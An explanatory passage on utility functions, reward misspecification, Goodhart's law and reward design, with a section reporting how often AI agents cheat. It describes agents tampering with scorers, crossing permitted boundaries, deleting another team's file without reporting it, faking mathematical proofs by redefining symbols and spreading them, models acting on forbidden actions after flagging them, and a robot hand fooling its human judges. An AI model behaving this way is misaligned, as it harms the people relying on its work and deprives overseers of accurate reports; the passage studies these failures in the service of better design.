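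In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) test the rankings more severely by varying the outcomes by degree. They turned each of 100 of the original statements into seven versions, ordered from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 other statements. A model that chooses a modest improvement over some alternative should also choose a bigger improvement over that alternative. The share of trials in which the model picks a version should therefore never fall as the versions become more desirable.

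On average, only 59.5% of the ladders' curves passed. Yet when models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time. They knew which version was better but did not apply that consistently against a third option. Size was no guide within the GPT-5.4 family:

| Model | Curves that never fall, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
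| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering raised the scores of all three models, but it lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5% to 70.7%. Most curves rose overall, but the test is strict, and one small dip among seven points fails the whole curve. The test is lenient in one way, because a completely flat curve passes, and Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score at 80.1%, had notably flat curves. These results suggest that a utility function captures the broad pattern of a model's choices but often gets close comparisons wrong.

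### Do the models act on these preferences?

In all those tests, the models' answers had no consequences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (*AI Revealed Preferences*, 2026) made 20 models start work on whichever task they chose. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones, which supports the original finding. The models tended to choose shorter versions of tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, more often than shorter versions of creative ones. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, an effect equivalent to choosing such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14% of the time.

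Choosing a task is still a choice between two options on a screen. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. In the prompt, they promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low.

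Judges who could not see the promise preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. An instruction stressing the need to do well produced the better entry 76.8% of the time and had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models had room to improve. Promising to fund something harmful made the work worse, so outcomes can affect a model's effort, but the fitted utilities didn't predict when they would.

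A score can therefore predict a language model's answers to one kind of question very well but predict little of its behaviour elsewhere. Such a score is much more informative than the "please hold" bot's empty one, but it falls far short of a goal that the model pursues wherever it works.

### A chess engine, a self-driving car and a service agent

The three kinds of system in earlier sections differ in which claims hold for them.

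| System | Written score | Fitting score that predicts new choices | Pursued score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, playing chess | Yes: 1, 0 or −1 for the result | Yes, within chess | Largely, through its search |
| Gigaflow's simulated car | Yes, during training | Partly | Unclear |
| Airline agent with only a system prompt | None for this job | Weakly | Little evidence |

AlphaZero comes closest to having a utility function in every sense. Its designers wrote one, and it searches for moves with higher estimated utility. Those estimates come from a neural network and can be wrong, so a move that looks like a strange preference may be a mistake about who is winning.

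Gigaflow's car was trained on a written reward but doesn't calculate it while driving. Its network takes the reward's weights as inputs, and changing them changes how the car drives, so something like the score influences its actions. This doesn't show that the car works out the score of each possible future. A car that plans with a rulebook does compare possible futures as it drives, but if the rulebook has gaps or ranks continuous quantities in strict order, the car's goal isn't a utility function.

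The firm wrote the airline agent's goals without numbers, and the model's developer trained it on rewards unrelated to this airline. An observer could fit a score to the agent's past decisions about fees and vouchers, but a new model or a reworded prompt might make that score useless.

The firm might try to fill the gap by asking the model to estimate what customers want. If a model estimates that a passenger would pay $80 for a window seat and $50 for an aisle seat, it should also estimate that the passenger would pay $30 to swap the aisle seat for the window. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) examined numerical estimates of this kind in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and found that no single utility function could faithfully reproduce the models' answers. An agent that relied on such estimates could value the same seat differently depending on how it asked the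 question.

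## Why does optimising a written score depart from what its designers wanted?

A written score usually leaves something out. In a weighted sum, an attribute that the designer didn't mention has a weight of zero, so a system that maximises the sum will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in something that counts. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in its path, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such accident in advance.

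An omission from the score can go unnoticed for a long time, because raising the score often helps at first. Suppose a support team splits 100 units of effort between speed (a) and accuracy (b). The true utility is √a + √b, so each extra unit of either helps less than the one before. The written score counts only a.

| Effort on speed (written score) | Effort on accuracy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
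| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

At the start, moving one unit from accuracy to speed gains about 0.11 and loses about 0.06. After 50 units, each further move loses more than it gains, and after 80 units, customers are worse off than at the start. The written score rises throughout, so a manager who stopped a trial at 50 units would conclude that the score works well.

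### When an incomplete score must do harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this result. In their model, a person wants more of every attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The person writes a score that covers only some of them, and a robot goes on improving that score indefinitely. For any level of true utility, however low, the robot will eventually push the person below it if two conditions hold:

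- Going too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. This is typically the case when each attribute brings diminishing returns, or costs more and more of the others.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The theorem holds for any attributes the designer picks and any method the robot uses. In the support example, the team can't put less than zero effort into accuracy, so utility can't fall below 10. If the team could also do active harm, such as giving advice that costs customers their savings, utility could fall much further.

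Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four values can't total more than 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a true utility of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 for each and zero for the other two, for a true utility of 14.1.

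One remedy is to make the robot leave every attribute omitted from the score unchanged. Any gain in the score is then a real gain. But the designer has to protect attributes that nobody has listed, and protecting them can prevent any improvement. The support team would stay at 20 and 80, because it can only reply faster by taking effort away from accuracy.

The person can also rewrite the score at regular intervals to cover whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement for a while if the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than the person can react. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome in the model, provided the person can always change the score.

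### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. This became known as Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

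- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so picking the highest score also picks a lucky error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
- Extremal: the proxy tracks the goal in ordinary conditions but not at extremes. Five more minutes may improve a support call, but five more hours won't.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together, but raising one doesn't raise the other. A teacher who alters test scores doesn't teach anyone anything.
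- Adversarial: someone with different aims exploits the measure. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

The regressional kind is often mild, because choosing the higher score still helps. If the goal and the error are independent, follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions and vary equally, half of any apparent gain is real on average. For example, a reply that scores 4 points above average can be expected to be 2 points better than average.

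That reassurance depends on large errors being very rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, a higher score goes with a lower true value among the highest-scoring options. For example, if a judge marks replies out of 10 but gives 500 by mistake once in a thousand times, the best-scoring reply out of 10,000 almost certainly owes its score to such a mistake.

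### Larger networks that found the flaw

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports early experiments on whether more capable agents do more damage with a flawed score. The researchers wrote nine flawed scores for simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and blood-glucose control, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on these scores and measured how well the agents did by the true goal. In five of the nine cases, performance on the true goal got worse as the agents improved on the flawed score. In four of those five, it dropped suddenly once the agent's neural network passed a certain size.

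In one traffic case, the designers wanted a short average commute, but the score measured average speed. The agent controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp. Smaller neural networks merged the cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the cars on the ramp and never merged, so the highway traffic kept moving fast. Suppose there are 20 cars, and all of them travel at 25 m/s if one car merges. If that car stays on the ramp and the other 19 travel at 28 m/s, the average speed rises to 26.6 m/s, but the stopped car never finishes its commute.

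The score had this flaw from the start, but the smaller networks didn't exploit it, so testing only those would have given no warning. Checking whether the flawed and true scores were correlated wouldn't have helped much either, because they were positively correlated in most cases, including some where the agent exploited the flaw.

Pan and colleagues designed the flaws themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real scores fail. One of the five is also debatable. In the glucose simulation, larger networks reduced patients' health risk more, but this counted as a failure because Pan and colleagues had defined the patient's true goal as lowering the cost of treatment. In Riverraid, they rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks also earned more ordinary game points, which were the true goal.

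### Optimising against a learned judge

Developers of language models often replace a written formula with a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of replies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures what happens when a language model is heavily optimised against a reward model. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised replies against the smaller models while tracking the large model's score.

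The simplest method they used, best-of-n, generates n replies and keeps the one the small judge scores highest. The large model's score then follows

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far the chosen replies have moved from the model's usual ones, α sets the early gain and β the later harm. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives:

| Replies to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | True score (R) |
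|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 replies is worse than choosing from 10. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the true score also rose and then fell, following d(α − β ln d).

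They attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the judge's training data, the judge may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even after extra length stops improving them. Larger judges and more labels reduced the harm, while judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Under some simplifying assumptions, their formula implies that splitting the training into k rounds, each with a new judge trained on fresh labels, adds βd ln k to the true score. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of rewriting the score as conditions change.

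The size of the language model mattered less than Pan and colleagues' results might suggest. In a comparison of only two sizes, a model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same kind of curve in methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The peak is still hard to predict. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more labels, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes accurate formulas as a future goal.

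The experiment used a model in place of people, so it left out any gap between the reply people pick and the one that serves them best. ChatGPT's flattery in 2025 came from such a gap. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the judge.

### Is any proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy can never mislead. They call two scores hackable if there are policies π and π′ that the scores rank in opposite orders:

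J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ and J₂ are a policy's average returns under the two scores. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true score.

Suppose a robot cleans a house, and a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are each truly worth 1 point. If the proxy score counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though those two are worth more together. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot makes a fixed choice of rooms. It may give different scores to choices that are truly tied, or equal scores to choices that truly differ, but it never reverses a ranking.

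The safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Compare these two policies:

| Policy | Average true score | Average proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the whole house one day in six, at random | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Clean only the kitchen, every day | 1 | 0 |

The proxy now favours the worse policy. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the robot may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy will reverse the true order of some pair of policies unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true score does, or one of the two scores rates every policy the same. This is because choosing randomly between the best and worst policies can produce any average score between theirs. Here, kitchen-only sits a third of the way up one scale and at the bottom of the other. Some random mixture falls between those two points, so one score ranks it above kitchen-only and the other ranks it below.

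If the robot is limited to a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists. Limiting it to policies that already do well on the proxy doesn't help, because that set still contains enough random policies to make hacking possible.

This theorem rules out a perfect guarantee, but it doesn't imply that harm will occur, because the definition of hackability counts a disagreement of any size, in either direction. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, yet the existence of a policy that did so would make a dishwashing score hackable.

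*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition of reward hacking. The proxy has to be correlated with the true score under some ordinary starting policy, and optimising the proxy has to leave the true score lower than it was under that policy. By this standard, a support team that goes from 20 units of speed to 60 hasn't hacked its score, since true utility rises from 13.4 to 14.1, but a team that goes to 100 has, since its true utility falls below 13.4.

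### Why a person walks around the vase

Employers also write incomplete instructions, usually without disaster. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that contracts leave gaps because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some facts. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200 may not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

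Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase is in the way. The worker walks around the vase, even though the contract doesn't mention it. If the worker broke it, a court might make them pay, other employers might hear about it, and most people would feel ashamed. Both sides know these unstated terms are part of the deal, but a robot that learns only from the reward for boxes has no access to them.

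Adding a list of norms to the reward wouldn't be enough. Breaking the vase may be right if the boxes contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, but wrong if those patients consider the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore argue that an AI system needs a way to work out what the people around it would consider acceptable in each case.

A designer may do better by weakening the reward for the part of a job that is easy to measure. Economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom made this argument in 1991 about teachers, who may give pupils more test practice and less creative work if they are paid according to test scores. Similarly, a smaller reward for speed may let a self-driving car cooperate more with other drivers, which is harder to score.

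### Wrong score or failed training?

Amodei and colleagues separate bad behaviour that arises because the designer wrote the wrong objective from bad behaviour that arises because the system learned badly, for example from too little data, even though the objective was right. One way to tell which has happened is to check whether the bad behaviour earns a high score. The boat that circles a lagoon, the car that slows down for green lights and the support bot that raises its resolution rate by wearing customers out all earn high scores, so their scores are at fault. The imaginary maze-solver that learned to seek red things instead of doors scores zero when it walks past a blue door. Its score is correct, and the remedy is to train it with doors of other colours.

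A score learned from people's ratings can go wrong by treating a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers people who rate a situation highly because of what it leads to. A customer may be pleased to hear that an agent has opened a ticket, since tickets lead to refunds. A reward model that treats the ticket as valuable in itself will give high scores to an agent that keeps opening tickets but never issues a refund. In the example the paper analyses, even slight confusion between means and ends produces the worst possible policy.

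### How often current agents cheat

Recent tests measure how often AI agents take such shortcuts on realistic tasks. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

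Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates among the 20 models. The table gives some of the results, most of them from InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
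| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times, so the lowest rates may be based on very few cheating runs. The gap between 4% and 50% is far too large for the small number of runs to explain.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the rates at which AI models tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests. The models had to find a hidden string of characters without leaving the permitted systems. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that all five models tested tried to cheat, though nobody had prompted them to. The rates ran from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which made 67 attempts in 475 runs. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reviewed the runs may have missed some cases.

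Cheating can also spread between agents. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents that had to prove mathematical conjectures. One found that it could make a conjecture trivially true by redefining its symbols, without changing its text. The platform saved every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs. The group soon had "solutions" to all 34 remaining problems.

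A case like this doesn't show how much the agents influenced each other. In another incident, OpenAI agents shared exploits on a message board, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that they probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Even so, agents in both incidents could copy a cheat that another agent had found, so an agent that rarely cheats when working alone may cheat more often in a group.

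### Do more capable models understand what people mean?

There is a good argument that these problems should shrink as models improve. Unlike the box-moving robot, which had no information about vases, a language model has been trained on an enormous amount of text about what people value and can usually state what an instruction was meant to achieve. It can fill gaps in its instructions much as a worker fills gaps in a contract. Recent, highly capable models had the lowest rates in Gray Swan's results, which fits this view.

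However, an AI system can understand what its designers want and still act against it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules and made exceptions for itself. Unlike the box-moving robot, these models understood what was intended. Rates of attempted cheating also didn't fall steadily with newer versions. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%.

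AISI thinks that cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, not on capability alone. That would explain why Grok 4.7 cheated in half of Gray Swan's runs while other recent models rarely did. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

Better understanding makes it possible for a model to respect what its designers left unsaid, but whether it does seems to depend on its training. A constant or even falling rate of cheating is not necessarily safe either. AISI warns that more capable models may find cheats that are harder to detect and do more damage. A support agent that handled 10,000 requests a day and cheated at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% would cheat about 80 times a day.

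## How can designers test and repair a scoring function?

Designers can find some faults in a scoring function before they train a system on it. They can imagine a few outcomes, add up the score for each, and check whether the totals rank them sensibly. Knox and colleagues used this method in several of the eight checks they applied to 19 papers on teaching cars to drive by reinforcement learning. They examined ten of the papers in detail and wrote to the researchers for information the papers left out.

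A score that fails any of the first five checks in the table has a fault, while failure on any of the last three is a warning.

| Check | Question for the designer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Does the score reward a way of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, instead of a result? | Yes in 13 of 19 papers |
| 2. Order of preference | Does the score agree with people about which of two drives is better? | 7 of 9 scores put a crash above staying parked |
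| 3. Risk tolerance | At what crash rate does driving score the same as staying parked? | All 9 scores tolerated far too many crashes |
| 4. Loopholes | Does a bad habit raise the score? | One paper described a racing car that always kept to the centre of the track |
| 5. Missing attributes | Does the score ignore a result that people care about? | Yes in all 10 papers |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Do two terms count the same result, as collision and repair-cost penalties both count damage to the car? | No count given |
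| 7. Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the score until the system behaved well? | Yes in all 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | Does the paper leave out part of the score or the task? | Yes in 9 of 10 papers |

To test for a loophole, the designer takes a drive that includes a bad habit, removes the habit while changing as little else as possible, and scores both versions. If the original scores higher, the scoring function probably has a loophole.

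Some developers report doing parts of this. Sisask and colleagues traced some of their car's traffic violations to gaps in its reward. Waymo has the pairs of poor and improved drives that the loophole check needs, but it describes using the improved drives to retrain its Driver, not to test its score. Knox and several colleagues worked at Bosch, a large supplier to carmakers, but they checked published research, not Bosch's products.

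### A crash or a parked car?

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten detailed papers gave enough information to calculate both scores, and in seven of those nine the car that crashed scored higher.

One of the seven is a 2019 paper by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka. According to Knox and colleagues, its scoring function takes the smaller of the car's speed in metres per second and 10 minus that speed, then subtracts 0.1, every tenth of a second. A collision subtracts 10 points. At a steady 5 m/s on a straight road, the car gains 4.9 points every tenth of a second, enough to offset a crash in about a fifth of a second. A car that drives this way for 25 seconds and then crashes scores about 1,215, while a parked car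 scores slightly below zero.

The same check can find subtler faults. Suppose a score gives a car credit for the share of the route it completes. One taxi service always drops its passengers off halfway. Another cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both score 50% on average, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second service, and most passengers would probably agree.

### How many crashes would the score accept?

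Two scores in the review put the parked car above the crash, but that doesn't make them strict enough. The third check offers a choice between staying parked and a gamble, much like the gambles that measured the traveller's utilities on the way to the airport. The designer finds the probability p of a successful trip at which the two are equally good:

U(parked) = p × U(success) + (1 − p) × U(crash)

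There are then p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash. Since the crash happens halfway, the distance per crash is

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

Suppose a 10 km trip is worth 100, staying parked 0 and a crash −100. Then p is 0.5, which means one successful trip for each crash, or one crash every 15 km. A system that maximised this score would drive rather than stay parked even if it crashed every 16 km.

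*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) cites two rates for human drivers, one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in harder places such as San Francisco. To hold a car to the first rate, the score must require 79,999.5 successful trips for every crash, so the crash penalty has to be about 8 million. The second rate would need a penalty of only about 248,000. The choice of human benchmark therefore changes the penalty about 32-fold.

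Knox and colleagues compared the nine scores with the estimated crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Even under the strictest score, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as those drivers would have been acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing video game, so real-world standards don't apply to it.

A lenient score doesn't always produce reckless driving. Cornelisse and colleagues built simulated road users for testing other systems, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.75 for a collision. A car that hits another and still arrives scores 0.25, which is more than the 0 for staying put. Yet in 10,000 new scenes, an average of only 0.44% of the cars collided, because they could nearly always reach the goal without a collision and score 1. Comparing 0.25 with 0 shows what a system would accept if it had no better option, but good drivers usually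 have one. Even so, if a car covers 100 metres in each nine-second scene, 0.44% is one collision about every 23 km.

One defence of low penalties is that heavy ones prevent learning. An untrained car crashes constantly. With a penalty of 8 million, it would correctly learn that it drives too badly to be on the road, and might then stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. The true score defines the task, so it should not depend on the car's current skill. This seems right in principle, but they left it to later work to show that cars can learn this way.

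Weights of this size are hard to choose by intuition, so Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every attribute in money. Government agencies already put a price on small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation used 11.6 million dollars per statistical life in 2020, so avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone is worth 11.60 dollars. If an hour of a passenger's time is worth 20 dollars (an invented figure), the car should accept a delay of up to about 35 minutes to avoid that chance. Other attributes are harder to price, such as a passenger's fear when the car brakes safely but later than a person would.

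*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found that these faults were still common in more recent driving research. Many scores gave every collision the same penalty, whether it was a low-speed bump or hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Several left out comfort. The review calls for a standard way to validate rewards.

### Hints that don't change the goal

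Designers can first check the shaping rewards, which are extra rewards they add to speed up learning. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, collecting the reward whenever it was heading towards the goal.

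*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes how added rewards can lead an agent to go in circles instead of reaching its goal. Suppose each step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back. With enough repeats, it scores more than it would by reaching the goal.

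Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a safe form for such hints. The designer gives each situation s a potential Φ(s), a rough estimate of how promising it is. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. Take γ = 1, which means no discount, and let the potential rise by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 3 extra and a step back loses 3, so going forward and back costs 2, just as it did without the hints. The same is true of any loop. In a circle from s₀ to s₁ to s₂ and back, the hints add up to

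(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + (Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₂)) = 0

With a discount, the hints from a single circle may not cancel exactly, but circling still doesn't increase the total over a whole trajectory. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the discounted hints add up to the same amount for every policy with the same starting point, so they can't change which policy is best. This requires a potential of zero wherever a trajectory can end. As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to subtract its potential. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the task, no other form of hint can guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

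In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested both kinds of hint in a small grid world. The agent saw only nearby squares and had to reach the opposite corner, in one task by passing through a gap in a line of lava. A naive bonus rewarded every step closer, with no penalty for steps away. An agent could collect a discounted total of about 2 by moving back and forth between two squares forever, while reaching the goal gave at most 1. The agent did not learn the task in any of the 20 runs with this bonus.

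Potential-based hints worked better, but the choice of potential mattered. In the lava task, agents given a potential that measured the shortest open path to the goal learned faster than agents without hints. A potential based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit and more than doubled deaths in the lava early in training.

The deaths are partly a side effect of the rule about endings. These potentials are negative until the end, when they jump to zero, so falling into the lava brings an immediate bonus. With straight-line distance, the bonus is about 0.5 halfway along the path, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over a whole trajectory the hints still cancel out, and dying is never the best policy, but an agent early in its training hasn't yet learned this. The guarantee covers the best policy, not safety during learning, which matters if a machine learns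 in the real world.

Language models can now supply the hints. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), a vision language model provides the potential, and the guarantee holds even if the model's estimates are wrong or change during training. By contrast, the rewards that language models write in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) are not restricted to this form and have no such guarantee. For instance, a bonus that repeats at every step can give an agent a higher total score for finishing later.

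Potential-based shaping adds hints that speed up learning without changing which behaviour the original score ranks highest, even if that ranking is a mistake. If a score ranks crashing above staying parked, the hints will help the system learn that preference faster.

### What goes wrong when designers tune by trial and error

Most designers write a score, train a system, watch what it does and adjust the score. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. They then watched 30 people with research experience or training in the field spend an hour each designing a reward the same way.

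The task was a simple game on a grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was hungry unless it had eaten on the previous step, and it couldn't eat while thirsty. After each step, it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim was to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise matched this aim exactly, and every available learning method could learn from it.

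Participants chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. Nearly all added rewards or penalties for thirst. One chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. Under these numbers, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, because the agent collects 0.3 on most steps and never risks getting thirsty on the walk to the food. This happens even though the numbers look sensible as ratings of each situation.

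In all, 53% of participants submitted a reward whose best policy did not match the aim. Most had judged how good each situation was on its own, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. With the food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards worked, but with them in opposite corners, only 47% did. A designer who tested only the easier layout could have missed the fault.

Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, where a reward suits one learning method but not others. Of 22 participants, 15 had tried and dropped a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard methods. With one method, a participant's rejected reward led to an average total of 138,092 fed steps over training, compared with 1,031 for the submitted reward. The study covered one small game and mostly students, so the exact rates may not apply to professional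 teams. Still, it is worrying that trained people so often failed at a task with a one-line correct answer.

Knox and colleagues accept some trial and error. A designer can use it for hints kept separate from the true score. It is also acceptable when watching the system changes the designer's mind about what the task requires, as long as any change to the score reflects only that new understanding.

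Language models now do much of this tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a model writes several rewards as code, trains a policy on each, keeps the best reward and revises it. In one round, eight rewards for teaching a robot to press a button led to success rates from 0% to 89%. Model-written rewards typically do much better on benchmarks than human-written ones.

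But high scores sometimes came from unnatural or harmful behaviour. A robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with over 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kg. Nine policies for walking or crawling earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. The benchmark was partly at fault, since simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. Automating trial and error makes it faster, but the result still depends on the score used to judge each attempt.

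### Learning the score from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two drives or replies is better than to choose weights. A reward model uses such choices to learn a score, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = e^G(A) / (e^G(A) + e^G(B))

G(A) and G(B) are the learned scores. If G(A) is 2 and G(B) is 1, people should choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. If people choose A 90% of the time, the fitted difference between the scores is ln 9, or about 2.2.

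A backflip is hard to define with a formula, but people can easily recognise one. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. The method can also teach a system to fool the people judging it. In another of their tests, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding the object.

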